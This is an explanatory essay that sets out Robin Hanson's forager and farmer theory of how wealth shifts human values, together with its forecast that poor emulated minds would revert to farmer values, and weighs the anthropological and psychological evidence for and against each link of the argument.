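# Robin Hanson's forager and farmer theory of values and what it predicts for emulated minds

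## What Hanson claimed about foragers, farmers and wealth

Robin Hanson proposed his forager and farmer theory to explain why human values change over long stretches of history. Humans evolved as foragers (hunter-gatherers). Farming pushed them into habits that felt unnatural, and Hanson thinks the wealth of the industrial age has let them drift back toward forager values. He considers modern liberals' values closer to those of foragers, and traditional conservatives' values closer to those of farmers. He also applies the theory to emulated minds, which would be computer models of particular people's brains and do not exist yet. He expects these minds to be poor, and so to lean back toward farmer values.

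Hanson is an associate professor of economics with a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, according to George Mason University's page *Robin D. Hanson*.

### Three eras, and a possible fourth

Hanson divides the human past by how people made their living. Foraging lasted from a few million years ago to about 10,000 years ago, and foragers wandered in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people. Farming, in which he includes herding, lasted from then until a few hundred years ago, and most farmers lived in village communities of roughly 500 to 2,000. Industry followed, and most people now live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million.

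Growth sped up with farming and again with industry. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farmer population doubled about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. For a theory of values, though, the important difference is income. Ordinary people have been wealthy for a few centuries at most. Before industry, population grew roughly as fast as production, so foragers and farmers both lived near subsistence, with barely enough income to survive.

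Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the fourth era. An "em", short for whole brain emulation, would be made by scanning a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough em would behave much like the original person, so people could talk with it and persuade it to take a job. They could also copy it, and Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a "clan". Since employers could copy a trained worker at will, he expects wages to fall close to subsistence level, which for an em is the cost of running it, mainly hardware, energy and cooling.

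### Two types of people

On 4 October 2010 Hanson put a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, under the title *Two Types of People*. He described a type A and a type B without telling readers who they were. He asked them to think about which people around them belonged to which type, which type they respected more, and which they would rather be. His main traits pair off like this:

| | Type A | Type B |
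|---|---|---|
| Work | Fewer hours, in more complex and mentally challenging jobs | Longer, harder hours in more tedious and less healthy jobs |
| Sex and marriage | Open talk about sex, more promiscuity, acceptance of divorce and homosexuality | Greater faithfulness to spouses |
| Sharing | Discomfort with material inequality, pressure for redistribution | Less envy of those who have more |
| Authority | Leadership by consensus, long group discussion, an equal voice for all | Acceptance of hierarchy, including hereditary elites and slavery |
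| Religion | (no entry) | Belief in good and evil, and in powerful gods who enforce social rules |
| War | Discomfort with war and domination | Better warriors, less troubled by violence against outsiders |
| Children | Fewer of them, with little discipline; lessons in generosity, trust and honesty | A low place in the hierarchy, with less concern about violence toward them |
| Rules | Informal, personal settling of conflicts; freedom to leave | Strong honor and shame; attention to the specific rule over the whole person |
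| Place | Travel, exploration, frequent moves, love of nature | Life near one's birthplace; nature as something to rule |

Each type does better on some of the traits in the lists. Type A people eat and exercise better, while type B people are more polite, cleaner and more self-controlled, but also more stressed and more prone to suicide. Hanson added an important remark in brackets that the hereditary elites at the top of a type B society "act more type A". Those elites were the people in farming societies who had money, and he returned to them that December in a post on Greece and Rome.

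Hanson wrote that type A matched the modern, liberal side of today's culture wars reasonably well, and type B the traditional, conservative side. The two types also matched the difference between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. But he had drawn type A from accounts of foragers and type B from accounts of farmers, which is why their values are called forager-like and farmer-like. Forager-like values are leisure, sharing, equality, openness about sex, variety and group discussion. Farmer-like values are hard work, self-control, conformity, honor, religion and acceptance of hierarchy.

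National values vary mainly along two independent axes, and Hanson's theory concerns only one of them. Along that axis, poor nations put more weight on conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism and trust in authority, and rich nations put more on self-direction, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. The other axis separates the small-family values of countries such as the United States from the community values of countries such as Russia. A country's position on this second axis is not related to its wealth, and Hanson does not try to explain this axis with his forager and farmer theory.

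### Farmers when poor, foragers when rich

Hanson thinks that many of today's political disputes come down to a conflict between farmer and forager ways, and that forager ways have been slowly winning since the industrial revolution. He says people live as farmers when they are poor, but "prefer to buy a forager lifestyle when rich". On this view, forager habits are something like a luxury good, because a person with money to spare can work less, travel more and worry less about being punished by the neighbors for breaking rules.

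In Hanson's account, farming societies built up social pressures, and poverty makes people more sensitive to them. Poverty alone does not produce farmer values, because foragers were poor too.

Hanson's rule is about whole societies over long periods, and he does not say that a person's income determines their politics. Among people of equal wealth, some feel the farmer-like pressures more strongly than others, and Hanson suggests that we tend to call these people conservatives.

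So the theory packs together a description, a cause and a forecast, and someone could accept one of them without the others.

The descriptive part of Hanson's theory consists of the lists of forager and farmer values and the claim that evolution made the forager values natural for humans. Hanson argues that in ten thousand years of farming, humans had time to adapt only partly, both genetically and culturally.

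He looked for the cause in norm enforcement, the ways a group makes its members follow its rules, such as scolding, shunning, exile or the threat of divine punishment. He proposed mechanisms in two more posts that week. In *Fear Made Farmers*, Hanson argued that enforcement rests on fear of serious harm, which people living near subsistence feel more easily than comfortable people do. (He also filled in the missing forager entry for religion, a "vague spirituality".) In *Towns Norm Best*, he argued that rumor and shunning work best in communities of a few thousand people, larger than a forager's circle and smaller than a modern city.

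Hanson closed the week with a forecast in *Forage vs Farm Future*. He expected that if people kept getting richer, there would be less war, less physical cruelty to humans and animals, more promiscuity and more respect for the environment. The exception was schools and workplaces, where he expected people to accept still more ranking and domination, because industrial incomes depend on it. At the extreme, he imagined people living for a time as bands of foragers again, wandering through forests that robots keep free of predators and famine.

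In the longer run, however, Hanson forecast that if life stays competitive, the habits that last will be the adaptive ones, those that tend to leave more descendants or copies in a given environment. He doubted that either foraging or farming would fit future worlds well, but he thought farming the better starting point, because farmers had used religion, honor and politeness to push people rather quickly into behavior that felt wrong to them. These methods could work again in stranger conditions.

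His example was ems. In 2010 he wrote, tentatively, that religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves came along, and that their low incomes might help fear-based enforcement take hold.

### From a week of posts to a book

Hanson had made part of this argument before October. In *Self-Control Is Slavery*, from June 2010, he argued that farming had made humans more sensitive to culture, so that social sanctions could push them against their own inclinations, and that people experience this sensitivity as self-control. He argued that industry then took the process further through school and mass media. In this account control only increases, and Hanson ended by suggesting that our descendants may evolve even more of it. He added the idea that wealth lets people slip back in October.

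The blogger Razib Khan responded to the October posts on 8 October with *Farmers, foragers, and us* (2010). Three days later, Hanson discussed liberal foragers and conservative farmers on Arin Greenwood's *FIRE Podcast* (2010).

Hanson offered the two lists as a summary of "many books and articles" he had read over a year, and he cited no source for any single trait. Some of his reading on foragers can still be traced. In *Forager Facts* (2010), David Youngberg and Hanson used an existing dataset of ethnographies to collect statistics on small nomadic bands. Among other things, they found that these bands taught children to be more generous, trusting and honest than relatively modern societies did. All three virtues are in the type A list. Because the comparison was with relatively modern societies, the paper doesn't provide similar support for the type B list. It was not formally published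 until August 2023, when Youngberg and Hanson revised the abstract.

In an exchange about polygamy and promiscuity under his Overcoming Bias post on the podcast, Hanson wrote that the world is too complex for the forager and farmer distinction to explain every pattern in the data, but he called the idea "a good robust first cut".

Six years later, Hanson made this first version of the theory part of the framework of *The Age of Em*. The book mostly applies standard physics, economics and social science to a world full of ems, and the theory of values appears in two places. "Modes", an early chapter on past eras, gives the whole argument that strong cultural pressure turned foragers into farmers, that wealth has weakened this pressure, and that future individuals must eventually become adaptive and poor, which moves them back toward farmer culture. Much later, in the chapter "Society", Hanson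 lists the values he expects ems to have.

A revised paperback followed in 2018, with 18% more words and 42% more citations. Hanson's blog post on the release, *Age of Em Paperback*, lists five new sections, none with a title about foragers or farmers. In the same post, he put the chance that his analysis will usefully inform the real future at 5% or more. This would require something like ems to be the first human-level machine intelligence, and Hanson to be mostly right about what follows.

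Hanson has also written about the theory outside the book. In an August 2017 post, he recast the difference between left and right as how readily people hand problems to a discussion among the whole group. He said they do this sooner when they feel rich and safe. In a March 2019 post, he called the drift from farmer back to forager attitudes his "favorite" one-factor theory of how social attitudes have changed over the last few centuries. Both posts are in *Our Past*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's writing.

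*Staying Like Foragers*, a more recent restatement, follows trends up to 2026 and credits earlier authors with related ideas, including the anthropologist Christopher Boehm and the historian Ian Morris. It also reports a small test. Hanson asked three language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and score each as a move toward forager style, toward farmer style, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% went toward the forager style in the century to 2026. The share was 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% between 1400 and 1726. The same models chose and scored the changes, so the figures measure how well the labels fit the models' account of Western history.

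### The argument as a chain

Put in order, with the book's additions, Hanson's reasoning from hunter-gatherers to ems has seven links.

1. Foragers and farmers lived by different values, and evolution had fitted humans to the forager ones.
2. Forager values resemble those of liberals and rich countries today, and farmer values those of conservatives and poor countries.
3. Farming required behavior that felt unnatural, and farming societies got it through strong norm enforcement, including religion.
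4. Such enforcement grips poor people harder than rich ones. As industry made people rich they drifted back toward forager values, except where their incomes depend on doing otherwise.
5. The present mix of wealth and non-adaptive behavior, which Hanson calls the "dreamtime", cannot last. Without strong global coordination, competition will eventually make our descendants adaptive and poor.
6. Ems would be an early case, because cheap copying drives their wages down to near subsistence.
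7. Ems would still have human minds, so poverty should move their values as it moved those of farmers. They would care more than we do about honor, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety. Hanson makes an exception for sex, where he expects attitudes to stay forager-like.

Links 3 and 4, on what made farmers behave as they did and how wealth affected that pressure, connect the history to the prediction about ems. Suppose that foragers did live as Hanson describes and that liberals do resemble them, but that something other than wealth caused the resemblance. Links 1 and 2 would still be true, but a poor em would have no particular reason to adopt farmer values. Links 5 and 6 are about competition and wages, and someone could accept both while expecting poor ems to hold values unlike those of any farmer who ever lived.

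## Whether foragers and farmers really differed in these ways

Anthropologists have measured some of the traits on Hanson's forager and farmer lists, such as hours of work, in many societies, but others are closer to general impressions. Hanson also uses the forager list as a guide to what human minds find natural, which only works if the foragers anthropologists visited resembled the ones who lived before farming.

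### Equality in nomadic bands

The best evidence for Hanson's account concerns power. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm described nomadic bands as reverse dominance hierarchies, in which ordinary members join forces to control anyone who tries to dominate them. They mock a boastful hunter, ignore or disobey a leader who gives orders, and in serious cases shun or expel the offender. Boehm thinks humans of the late Paleolithic, before farming, lived this way too. Hanson recommended the book in a blog post that Henderson, in *Reverse Dominance Hierarchies*, calls "brief but glowing".

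In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) looked for such practices in written accounts of four African hunter-gatherer groups that probably share no recent ancestry. From 666 observations they identified six things that kept people equal: frequent moves, open access to resources and information, wide sharing, leaders who could not coerce, decisions by consensus, and enforcement of social norms. In the three groups that mostly lived from day to day, people formed coalitions against anyone who acted superior. The fourth group invested more in future returns and used fewer of these checks.

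All this is close to Hanson's entries for sharing and authority. But Thomson and colleagues chose African groups because those groups are among the most egalitarian foragers. They had first searched accounts of 73 hunter-gatherer cultures around the world, and the 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They warn that their search terms may have skewed this result.

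Boehm's account also poses a problem for Hanson. Boehm thinks people tend to seek status and dominate others, so a band stays equal only because its members watch for anyone who tries. If he is right, the desire to rule may be as natural as the desire to have no ruler, and foragers had strong norm enforcement of their own rather than simply being equal when no one pressured them.

Youngberg and Hanson covered more traits in *Forager Facts*, using codes for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that researchers use for worldwide comparisons. About a fifth of these are foragers, according to Marlowe (2005). They compared the nomadic bands with the most modern societies in the sample, which are not the same as today's rich countries. The bands shared food more, had no rich and poor classes, and gave their leaders no formal powers. Wronged people punished the offender themselves,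 and parents never hit their children. Murder and suicide were rarer.

The paper included only small nomadic bands. An early reader objected that seven groups were too few to generalize from, and that leaving out groups that fished or had fixed settlements defined foragers too narrowly from the start.

*Relation of Child Training to Subsistence Economy* (Barry, Child and Bacon, 1959) found that farmers and herders, who keep their food in stores or in living animals, pushed children toward obedience and responsibility, while hunters and fishers pushed them toward independence and self-reliance. This is plausibly because a careless herder can ruin a family's food supply for months, while a hunter who tries something new and fails loses a day's food. Later comparisons found that industrial societies, like foragers, put less weight on obedience than peasants do, as Hanson's theory predicts. They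 also found that simple gardening societies resembled foragers in this respect, even though Hanson would count them as farmers.

### Foragers who settled down

The reader's objection about fishing and fixed settlements has become a major dispute in anthropology. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, criticize what they call the nomadic-egalitarian model. It holds that people before farming lived in mobile bands of up to several dozen, stored and owned little, and cooperated mostly within the band. It also holds that they were equals, at least with others of the same sex and similar age. Hanson's forager matches this model in almost every respect.

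Singh and Glowacki reply that people without farms lived in many other ways. On the Pacific Northwest Coast, peoples such as the Tlingit and Haida lived on salmon and other wild food in large, settled communities. They had ranks, and some kept slaves. The Calusa of southern Florida had a hereditary ruler who took tribute from 50 to 60 villages and supported full-time soldiers and priests, although crops added almost nothing to their diet. Hanson lists hereditary elites, slavery and a life spent near one's birthplace as farmer traits.

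Another of Hanson's readers proposed the Northwest Coast as a test of his claim about wealth, because its peoples were extraordinarily rich by forager standards. On equality, the test counts against his claim, since these peoples were less equal than poorer foragers. But the test is imperfect, because plentiful salmon may have fed a larger population without making each person much richer.

It is harder to say how common such societies were before farming. Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions, but they report substantial inequality in only 17, and only two of the 34 cases began more than 13,000 years ago. For earlier times they rely on inference. Settled and unequal societies tend to appear where wild food is dense, rich and predictable, and humans were harvesting shellfish systematically by about 160,000 years ago, so some of them probably settled down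 and formed ranks too. The inference is reasonable, but archaeologists have not found a settled, ranked society from 100,000 years ago.

Marlowe thinks settled foragers may have been fairly common just before farming began, but would leave them out of models of earlier periods. Boehm left them out of his database of 150 forager societies. Boehm's work and *Forager Facts* therefore support each other less than they seem to, because both set out to describe nomads.

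In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow make a case similar to Singh and Glowacki's, with evidence from the last 20,000 years. They stress that the same people could live in small mobile groups for one season and in a large settlement for the next.

Even nomadic foragers may be a poor guide to our ancestors, because anthropologists could only visit those whom farmers had not yet displaced or absorbed. Two studies found that recent foragers' land was no less productive than farmers' land, but they left out farmers in industrial societies, who hold many of the best river valleys, and counted wood and other plant matter that people cannot eat. Contact with farmers and herders also changed the remaining foragers. By one estimate, the Mbuti of central Africa got 60% of their calories through exchange with farmers. Early reports suggest that men inherited leadership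 among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the group most often used as a stand-in for our ancestors. That leadership declined after herding peoples took control of !Kung land in the 1920s. Some of the equality that later visitors admired may have come from this loss of independence.

The evidence is still consistent with a narrower version of Hanson's claim, that nomads with little to store had the politics he attributes to foragers. Settlement and defensible wealth seem to have brought hierarchy, and farming was the most common way to get both. But if many of our ancestors lived in ranked societies, then evolution did not adapt humans only to equality, and Hanson can't assume that farmers found hierarchy unnatural.

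### Women and sex

Youngberg and Hanson reported that forager bands generally considered men and women equal. Karnofsky, in *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad*, drew a much bleaker conclusion from a 1986 paper by Brian Hayden and colleagues, which scored 33 forager societies on 13 features. In 25 of them women apparently could not become leaders, and in 19 they had little or no voice in the band's affairs. Only six societies showed neither pattern. Four of these six barred women from hunting or from rituals, which left the Mara and the Agta as the best candidates for equality.

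The difference probably comes from asking different questions. An ethnographer can judge the status of women favorably overall while reporting details that suggest otherwise. One wrote that among the Mbuti a woman was in no way a man's inferior, but also that "a certain amount of wife-beating is considered good". Karnofsky seems right to trust specific observations more than broad verdicts. Women can have little say even in a band that stops its men from ruling one another.

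Youngberg and Hanson found that premarital sex, extramarital sex and polygamy were widespread among foragers, and that divorce was easy. In the 2010 version, half of forager women were in polygamous marriages, compared with 7% of women in the modern part of the sample. They also noted there that extramarital sex was usually not acceptable for women, so men and women were held to different standards.

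Some critics suspected that Hanson relied on a weaker source, *Sex at Dawn* (2010) by Christopher Ryan and Cacilda Jethá. The book argued that prehistoric people had many overlapping sexual partners and little jealousy, but many specialists rejected its argument. The pseudonymous blogger Roissy claimed that Hanson took much of his evidence from it. Hanson replied in *Response to Roissy* that he was "not relying much on Sex at Dawn at all." He made a more modest claim, that foragers were choosy and got jealous but changed partners much more often than farmers did. The ethnographic data give this claim some support independently of the book.

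### Violence

Hanson thinks war increased after the foraging era and later declined. In a June 2010 passage reprinted by the economics site Econlib (2010), he agreed that most of the "tribal" societies anthropologists study fight a great deal, but he regarded most of them as intermediate forms, already very different from our distant ancestors. A forager's enemies were scattered and owned little worth stealing, and captured women could easily escape. Denser settlement made targets easier to find, and herding helped armies travel.

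When a reader brought up forager violence that October, Hanson answered that it was "quite low". Another reader replied that up to 40% of adult men in forager tribes die in war. Scholars have disagreed just as widely. In 1978, Carol Ember reported that most hunter-gatherers went to war at least every two years, while Gerhard and Jean Lenski reported that war was rare or absent among most of them.

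The answer depends partly on who counts as a forager. In *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux*, Fry and Söderberg used fixed criteria to pick 21 nomadic societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and relied only on the best ethnographies. They reject the claims that nomadic foragers are warlike and that war killed a large share of people in the Pleistocene. This supports Hanson, but he and Youngberg had taken their nomads from the same sample, so the evidence is not fully independent. Lee, who began fieldwork with the !Kung in 1963, would also exclude settled foragers, as he writes in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*. If Singh and Glowacki are right about the past, excluding settled foragers removes some of the most important cases.

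It also matters whether the count covers war alone or all killing. Dunbar's *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* (2022) cites a review by Fry and Söderberg of 21 societies in which 56% of violent deaths came from violence within communities and 38% from violence between them. In one !Kung community, researchers recorded 55 killings over 40 years, and about 95% of the people involved came from the same band or a neighboring one. In Australia before European contact, 36% of women's skeletons and 22% of men's had skull fractures from blows. So foragers may have fought few wars and still killed one another fairly often, and the finding in *Forager Facts* that murder was rare looks less secure than the claim about war.

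Dunbar compared violent deaths as a share of adult deaths in 25 small-scale societies. Among hunter-gatherers, the share rose steadily with the size of the group living together. Among village farmers it did not keep rising, which Dunbar links to institutions such as feasts, men's clubs, recognized leaders and marriage rules. On this evidence, foragers kept the peace largely by living in small groups and walking away from quarrels, while farmers needed more institutions to live together because they could not easily leave.

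### Hours of work

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers the "original affluent society" and claimed that they worked only two to four hours a day. Comparing distant peoples is a poor test of this claim, because their climates and customs differ as well as their food supplies. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* by studying one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines, some of whom forage while others also work on farms.

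The researchers visited ten camps and noted what everyone was doing four times a day, recording 10,706 observations. Adults had less leisure in camps where farming and other non-foraging jobs made up more of the work outside camp. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, leisure fell by about two percentage points of daylight time. The team estimated that people who mainly farmed worked around 30 hours a week outside camp, compared with 20 for foragers. Women accounted for almost all of the change, and men's loss of leisure was too small to be statistically significant.

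This is good support for Hanson's claim about leisure, but it comes from unusual farmers. Few Agta own rice fields, and most of those who farm work on other people's land. The Agta also trade about half of their meat and fish, mostly for rice, which gives them more calories for each hour of foraging than their ancestors would have had.

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, suggest that markets may affect working hours more than farming does. They combined records of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies with surveys from 14 rich countries, and counted housework and childcare as work. Men who did no commercial work worked about 45 hours a week, while men whose work was fully commercial worked about 55. Women worked close to 55 hours either way. The Efe of central Africa, the closest to full-time foragers in the data, worked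 the second-fewest hours of all the groups. But on this evidence, rich societies have not returned to forager hours. Hanson partly allows for this, since he exempts workplaces from the drift back to forager ways.

In *Farmers, foragers, and us*, Khan questioned whether farmers had a strong work ethic. Peasants may have had little to do for much of the year, and may have been too poorly fed to work hard for long periods. Khan noted that histories of economic development describe a marked change in attitudes to work and time when peasants became factory workers.

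The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb* (2025), gives reason to think Khan was right about the rhythm of the work but underestimated the amount. A Roman writer on farming counted 290 working days a year, and medieval evidence suggests around 270. Assuming ten-hour days, Devereaux estimates 2,500 to 3,000 hours a year, compared with 2,080 for a full-time American worker. But peasants set their own hours, rested at midday and stopped to chat. Most also had far too little land to fill all those days, so they did not always use all the time they had available for work. Farmers worked long hours, as Hanson says, but working steadily by the clock seems to have come with industry.

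### Farmers differed too

Khan also objected to the farmer list. In the discussion of Hanson's posts, he placed societies on a scale of sexual norms, putting farmers who worked small gardens with hoes at one end, plough farmers at the other and foragers in between. If he is right, strict sexual rules belong to intensive plough farming rather than to farming in general.

Different kinds of farmers are more alike in how many children they want. Khan pointed out that hoe-farmers and plough-farmers both want more than foragers do, because a mobile band can manage only so many small children. The Agta fit this pattern. *Demography of grandmothering* (2025) reports that settled mothers who did more farming had 7.7 children on average, while mobile mothers who foraged more had 6.6.

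Khan also argued that elites were the main enforcers of strict norms, because they had property and honor to protect. Poor families needed their women to work in the fields, so they could not seclude them. His example was Saudi Arabia in 2010, where women in some rural areas reportedly still drove and worked, while oil money paid for religious police, separate spaces and drivers for women. He expected the rules to loosen if the country became poor. This is the reverse of Hanson's pattern, in which wealth frees people from farmer rules and the elites of farming societies act more like foragers. Khan offered the case as an illustration and gave no data. Both men could be right about different traits, since a lord could hunt, travel and take lovers while keeping his daughters under guard.

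Hanson conceded that there was room for further divisions, and that those between hoe, plough and herd were key ones among farmers. He called the theory a first cut, but even a first cut should separate farmers from foragers on most traits. If Khan's ordering is right, the theory puts hoe-farmers on the wrong side of that divide on sexual norms.

### Which traits hold up

The well-supported traits are mostly political and apply to nomadic foragers in particular. These people shared food widely, made decisions by discussion, gave leaders little power and could leave a group they disliked. There is also fairly good evidence that farmers and herders demanded more obedience from children, and that farmers had larger families.

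Researchers dispute whether foragers and farmers differed in leisure and war. Foragers probably worked less than farmers, though the best single study finds a clear difference only for women. Nomads probably fought fewer wars than settled peoples, but the result varies with the societies chosen. Researchers also disagree about whether egalitarian, nomadic bands were typical before farming, and Hanson's claim about human nature depends on the answer.

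Three claims have poor support: that forager men and women were equals, that foragers rarely killed one another, and that farmers shared one strict sexual code. Hanson cited only his general reading as evidence for some smaller entries, such as foragers' love of nature and farmers' politeness and cleanliness. The farmer list is weaker overall than the forager list because it has to cover groups as different as Papuan gardeners, Roman peasants and Arabian herders.

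## How social pressure made farmers, and whether wealth undoes it

If farming felt as unnatural as Hanson thinks, something must have kept people at it. In *Fear Made Farmers*, which *Our Past* reprints, he suggested that it was self-control and traced this to two sources. Farmers came to believe in powerful gods who grew angry at wrongdoing and punished it. They also lived in denser settlements, where neighbors could credibly threaten to shun a person for a specific offense.

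Both threats work through fear of ruin or death. A farmer with little stored food might die if the neighbors stopped helping, so Hanson thinks such threats easily swayed poor farmers. A rich person can survive a quarrel with the village, so the fear weakened as industry made people richer. He adds that the fear could influence farmers without their noticing it, and that farming societies probably ran better when people denied feeling pressure. This makes it hard to test the theory by asking people why they behave as they do.

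### Gossip in towns

Hanson used the example of spitting on the sidewalk to explain the threat of shunning in the Overcoming Bias post *Towns Norm Best*. In a band of a hundred or so, everyone already knows the spitter well, and one act barely changes their opinion. In a city, the witnesses are strangers who will probably never meet the spitter again. In a community of a few thousand, word reaches people who know almost nothing else about the spitter, and they may decide to deal with someone else. A neighbor who refuses to join in risks being shunned too, which keeps the punishment going.

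Hanson offered this as one of two theories of why social pressure weakens with wealth, but the argument is about the size of communities. It implies that a rich small town should stay strict and a poor city of millions should be relaxed. Wealth matters only because countries built large cities as they grew rich. One of Hanson's readers suggested that city people are relaxed because higher incomes reduce the consequences of breaking a rule, which would make wealth a direct cause.

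The same reader doubted that farmers had stronger norms. Foragers feared curses and the evil eye and pursued vendettas, so perhaps farmers just had more rules. Boehm's account of bands that shun and expel would-be rulers supports this doubt, and by 2017 Hanson himself was describing forager punishments ranging from scolding to death.

### Reminders of death

Hanson's main evidence that fear makes people conform came from terror management theory, whose supporters hold that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture's values. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some people to write about their own death and others about something else, then measure how strongly each group defends its country or norms. According to a summary Hanson quoted, researchers had published more than 175 experiments on the theory.

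Larger studies have since cast doubt on this literature. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a 1994 study in which Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Twenty-one American labs tested more than 2,200 participants. About half of the labs, chosen at random, were assigned a procedure developed with several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues allow that it may still be real under other conditions. They collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one of the original researchers had said that they would not run the study at that time.

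The overall estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Three defenders of the theory argued that the project's plan required at least 40 people per condition, and they found a significant effect when they left out the smaller labs. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analyzed the data under 45 combinations of rules for including labs and participants, and most gave evidence against the effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, also did not find the effect among 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

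An earlier step in the theory has held up better. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of about 3,400 participants across 22 labs in 11 countries. People who had written about their own death then produced more death-related words in a word puzzle than people who had written about dental pain. So a short exercise can make people think about death, but the project didn't test whether this makes them defend norms, which Hanson's argument requires.

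The failed replications take away Hanson's best experimental evidence, but they don't refute him, because even successful ones would have tested his claim about farmers only indirectly. The experiments remind people that they will die someday, as everyone does, rich or poor, whereas Hanson's farmers feared dying soon because of something they had done. The effects of a few minutes of writing are also weak evidence for the effects of a lifetime spent one bad harvest away from hunger.

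### Fear and conservatism

Hanson added another study to the post after a reader pointed him to it. In *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits*, Oxley and colleagues (2008) recruited 46 adults with strong political views in Lincoln, Nebraska. The researchers showed participants 33 images, three of them threatening, such as a large spider on a frightened person's face, and measured changes in skin conductance, which rises with sweat. They also played seven bursts of loud noise and measured how hard participants blinked. People who favored policies such as military spending, the death penalty and school prayer reacted more strongly to the threatening images (p = 0.05). The difference in blinking was not significant (p = 0.10) until the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and education.

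In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020), Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the result for pictures. They first tested 352 Americans and 81 people in the Netherlands with other threatening pictures and found no link. They then obtained the original pictures, registered their plan in advance and tested 202 people in Philadelphia, more than four times as many as in the original study. Again, conservatives' skin reacted no more strongly than liberals' did. They do not describe repeating the noise test, so the weaker result on blinking remains open.

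In *The psychophysiology of political ideology*, Osmundsen, Hendry and colleagues also found little support for the claim about skin responses in large samples of Danes and Americans. But people who reported stronger feelings about threatening pictures did differ in ideology from those who reported weaker ones. This pattern fits poorly with Hanson's view that the fear could affect people unconsciously.

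Oxley and colleagues compared people within one city in a rich country. A solid result would have helped explain why neighbors disagree about politics, but Hanson could not have learned from it whether poverty makes a whole society more fearful and therefore more obedient.

### Which came first, moralizing gods or wealth?

*The cultural evolution of prosocial religions* (Norenzayan, Shariff and colleagues, 2014) makes a more detailed case that religion played a role like the one Hanson gives it. People tend to behave better when they think someone is watching, and a god can watch everyone. Foragers' spirits usually had limited powers and little concern with human morality. As settled groups grew and competed, those that believed in "Big Gods", powerful gods who cared about right and wrong, cooperated better and had more children. Their religions then spread through conquest, migration and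 imitation.

This supports Hanson's view that religion helped large societies control behavior. But Norenzayan and colleagues want to explain why strangers cooperate, while Hanson also needs to explain why people put up with long days in the fields. They consider religion only one of several possible causes of cooperation, along with inherited leadership, property rights and markets. Their argument also doesn't require believers to be poor.

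Wealth plays the opposite role in Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues' *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions* (2015). Between about 500 and 300 BCE, new traditions, including Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism, appeared in China, India and the eastern Mediterranean. They put unprecedented emphasis on self-discipline, and many were moralizing. In the team's statistical model of when and where such traditions emerged, one of the best predictors was "energy capture", the amount of energy a society obtains, which they used as a measure of affluence. Baumard suggests that comfort turned people's attention from immediate needs to long-term plans, and that their religions changed to match.

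If Baumard and colleagues are right, these religions came more than 7,000 years too late to turn foragers into farmers. They also appeared as wealth was growing, which is when Hanson would expect self-denial to loosen.

Others have questioned this finding or found evidence that suits Hanson better. Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* quotes the evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi, who suspects that religion caused the affluence by increasing cooperation. Patheos' *Wealth and enlightenment in the ancient world* (2015) describes another study, which found that societies in harsh environments were more likely to have moralizing gods, as one would expect if fear helped such beliefs to spread. In a commentary quoted in Ancient Origins' *Wealth and Religion Tied through Time*, Banerjee and Bloom suggest that a society needs some wealth before moralizing religion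 appears, and that much greater wealth then makes people secular. If so, Hanson could be right about the last few centuries but wrong about how farming began.

Researchers have also used Seshat, a databank on past societies, to try to establish the order of events. In 2019 Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Beheim and colleagues replied that the result depended on treating missing evidence about such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. That is a serious problem for early societies, which left little or no writing. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis with the same overall conclusion. Even if the critics are right and moralizing gods helped to build large states, Hanson would still have to show that the first farming villages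 had them.

### Rich countries and poor countries

Hanson relies on the World Values Survey for evidence of how wealth affects values today. The best-known map of its results, by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Rich countries tend to be more secular and more concerned with self-expression, so Hanson's axis from poor to rich runs roughly diagonally across the map.

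Inglehart's explanation is close to Hanson's. He argued that people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about freedom and tolerance. But he also thought people form their basic values when young, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Hanson's mechanism has no such delay, so a rich adult who became poor should feel the old fears again. Inglehart and Welzel connect secular values with the rise of factories, and self-expression values with the later growth of services and knowledge work. If they are right, Hanson has combined two changes with different causes into one drift back to forager values.

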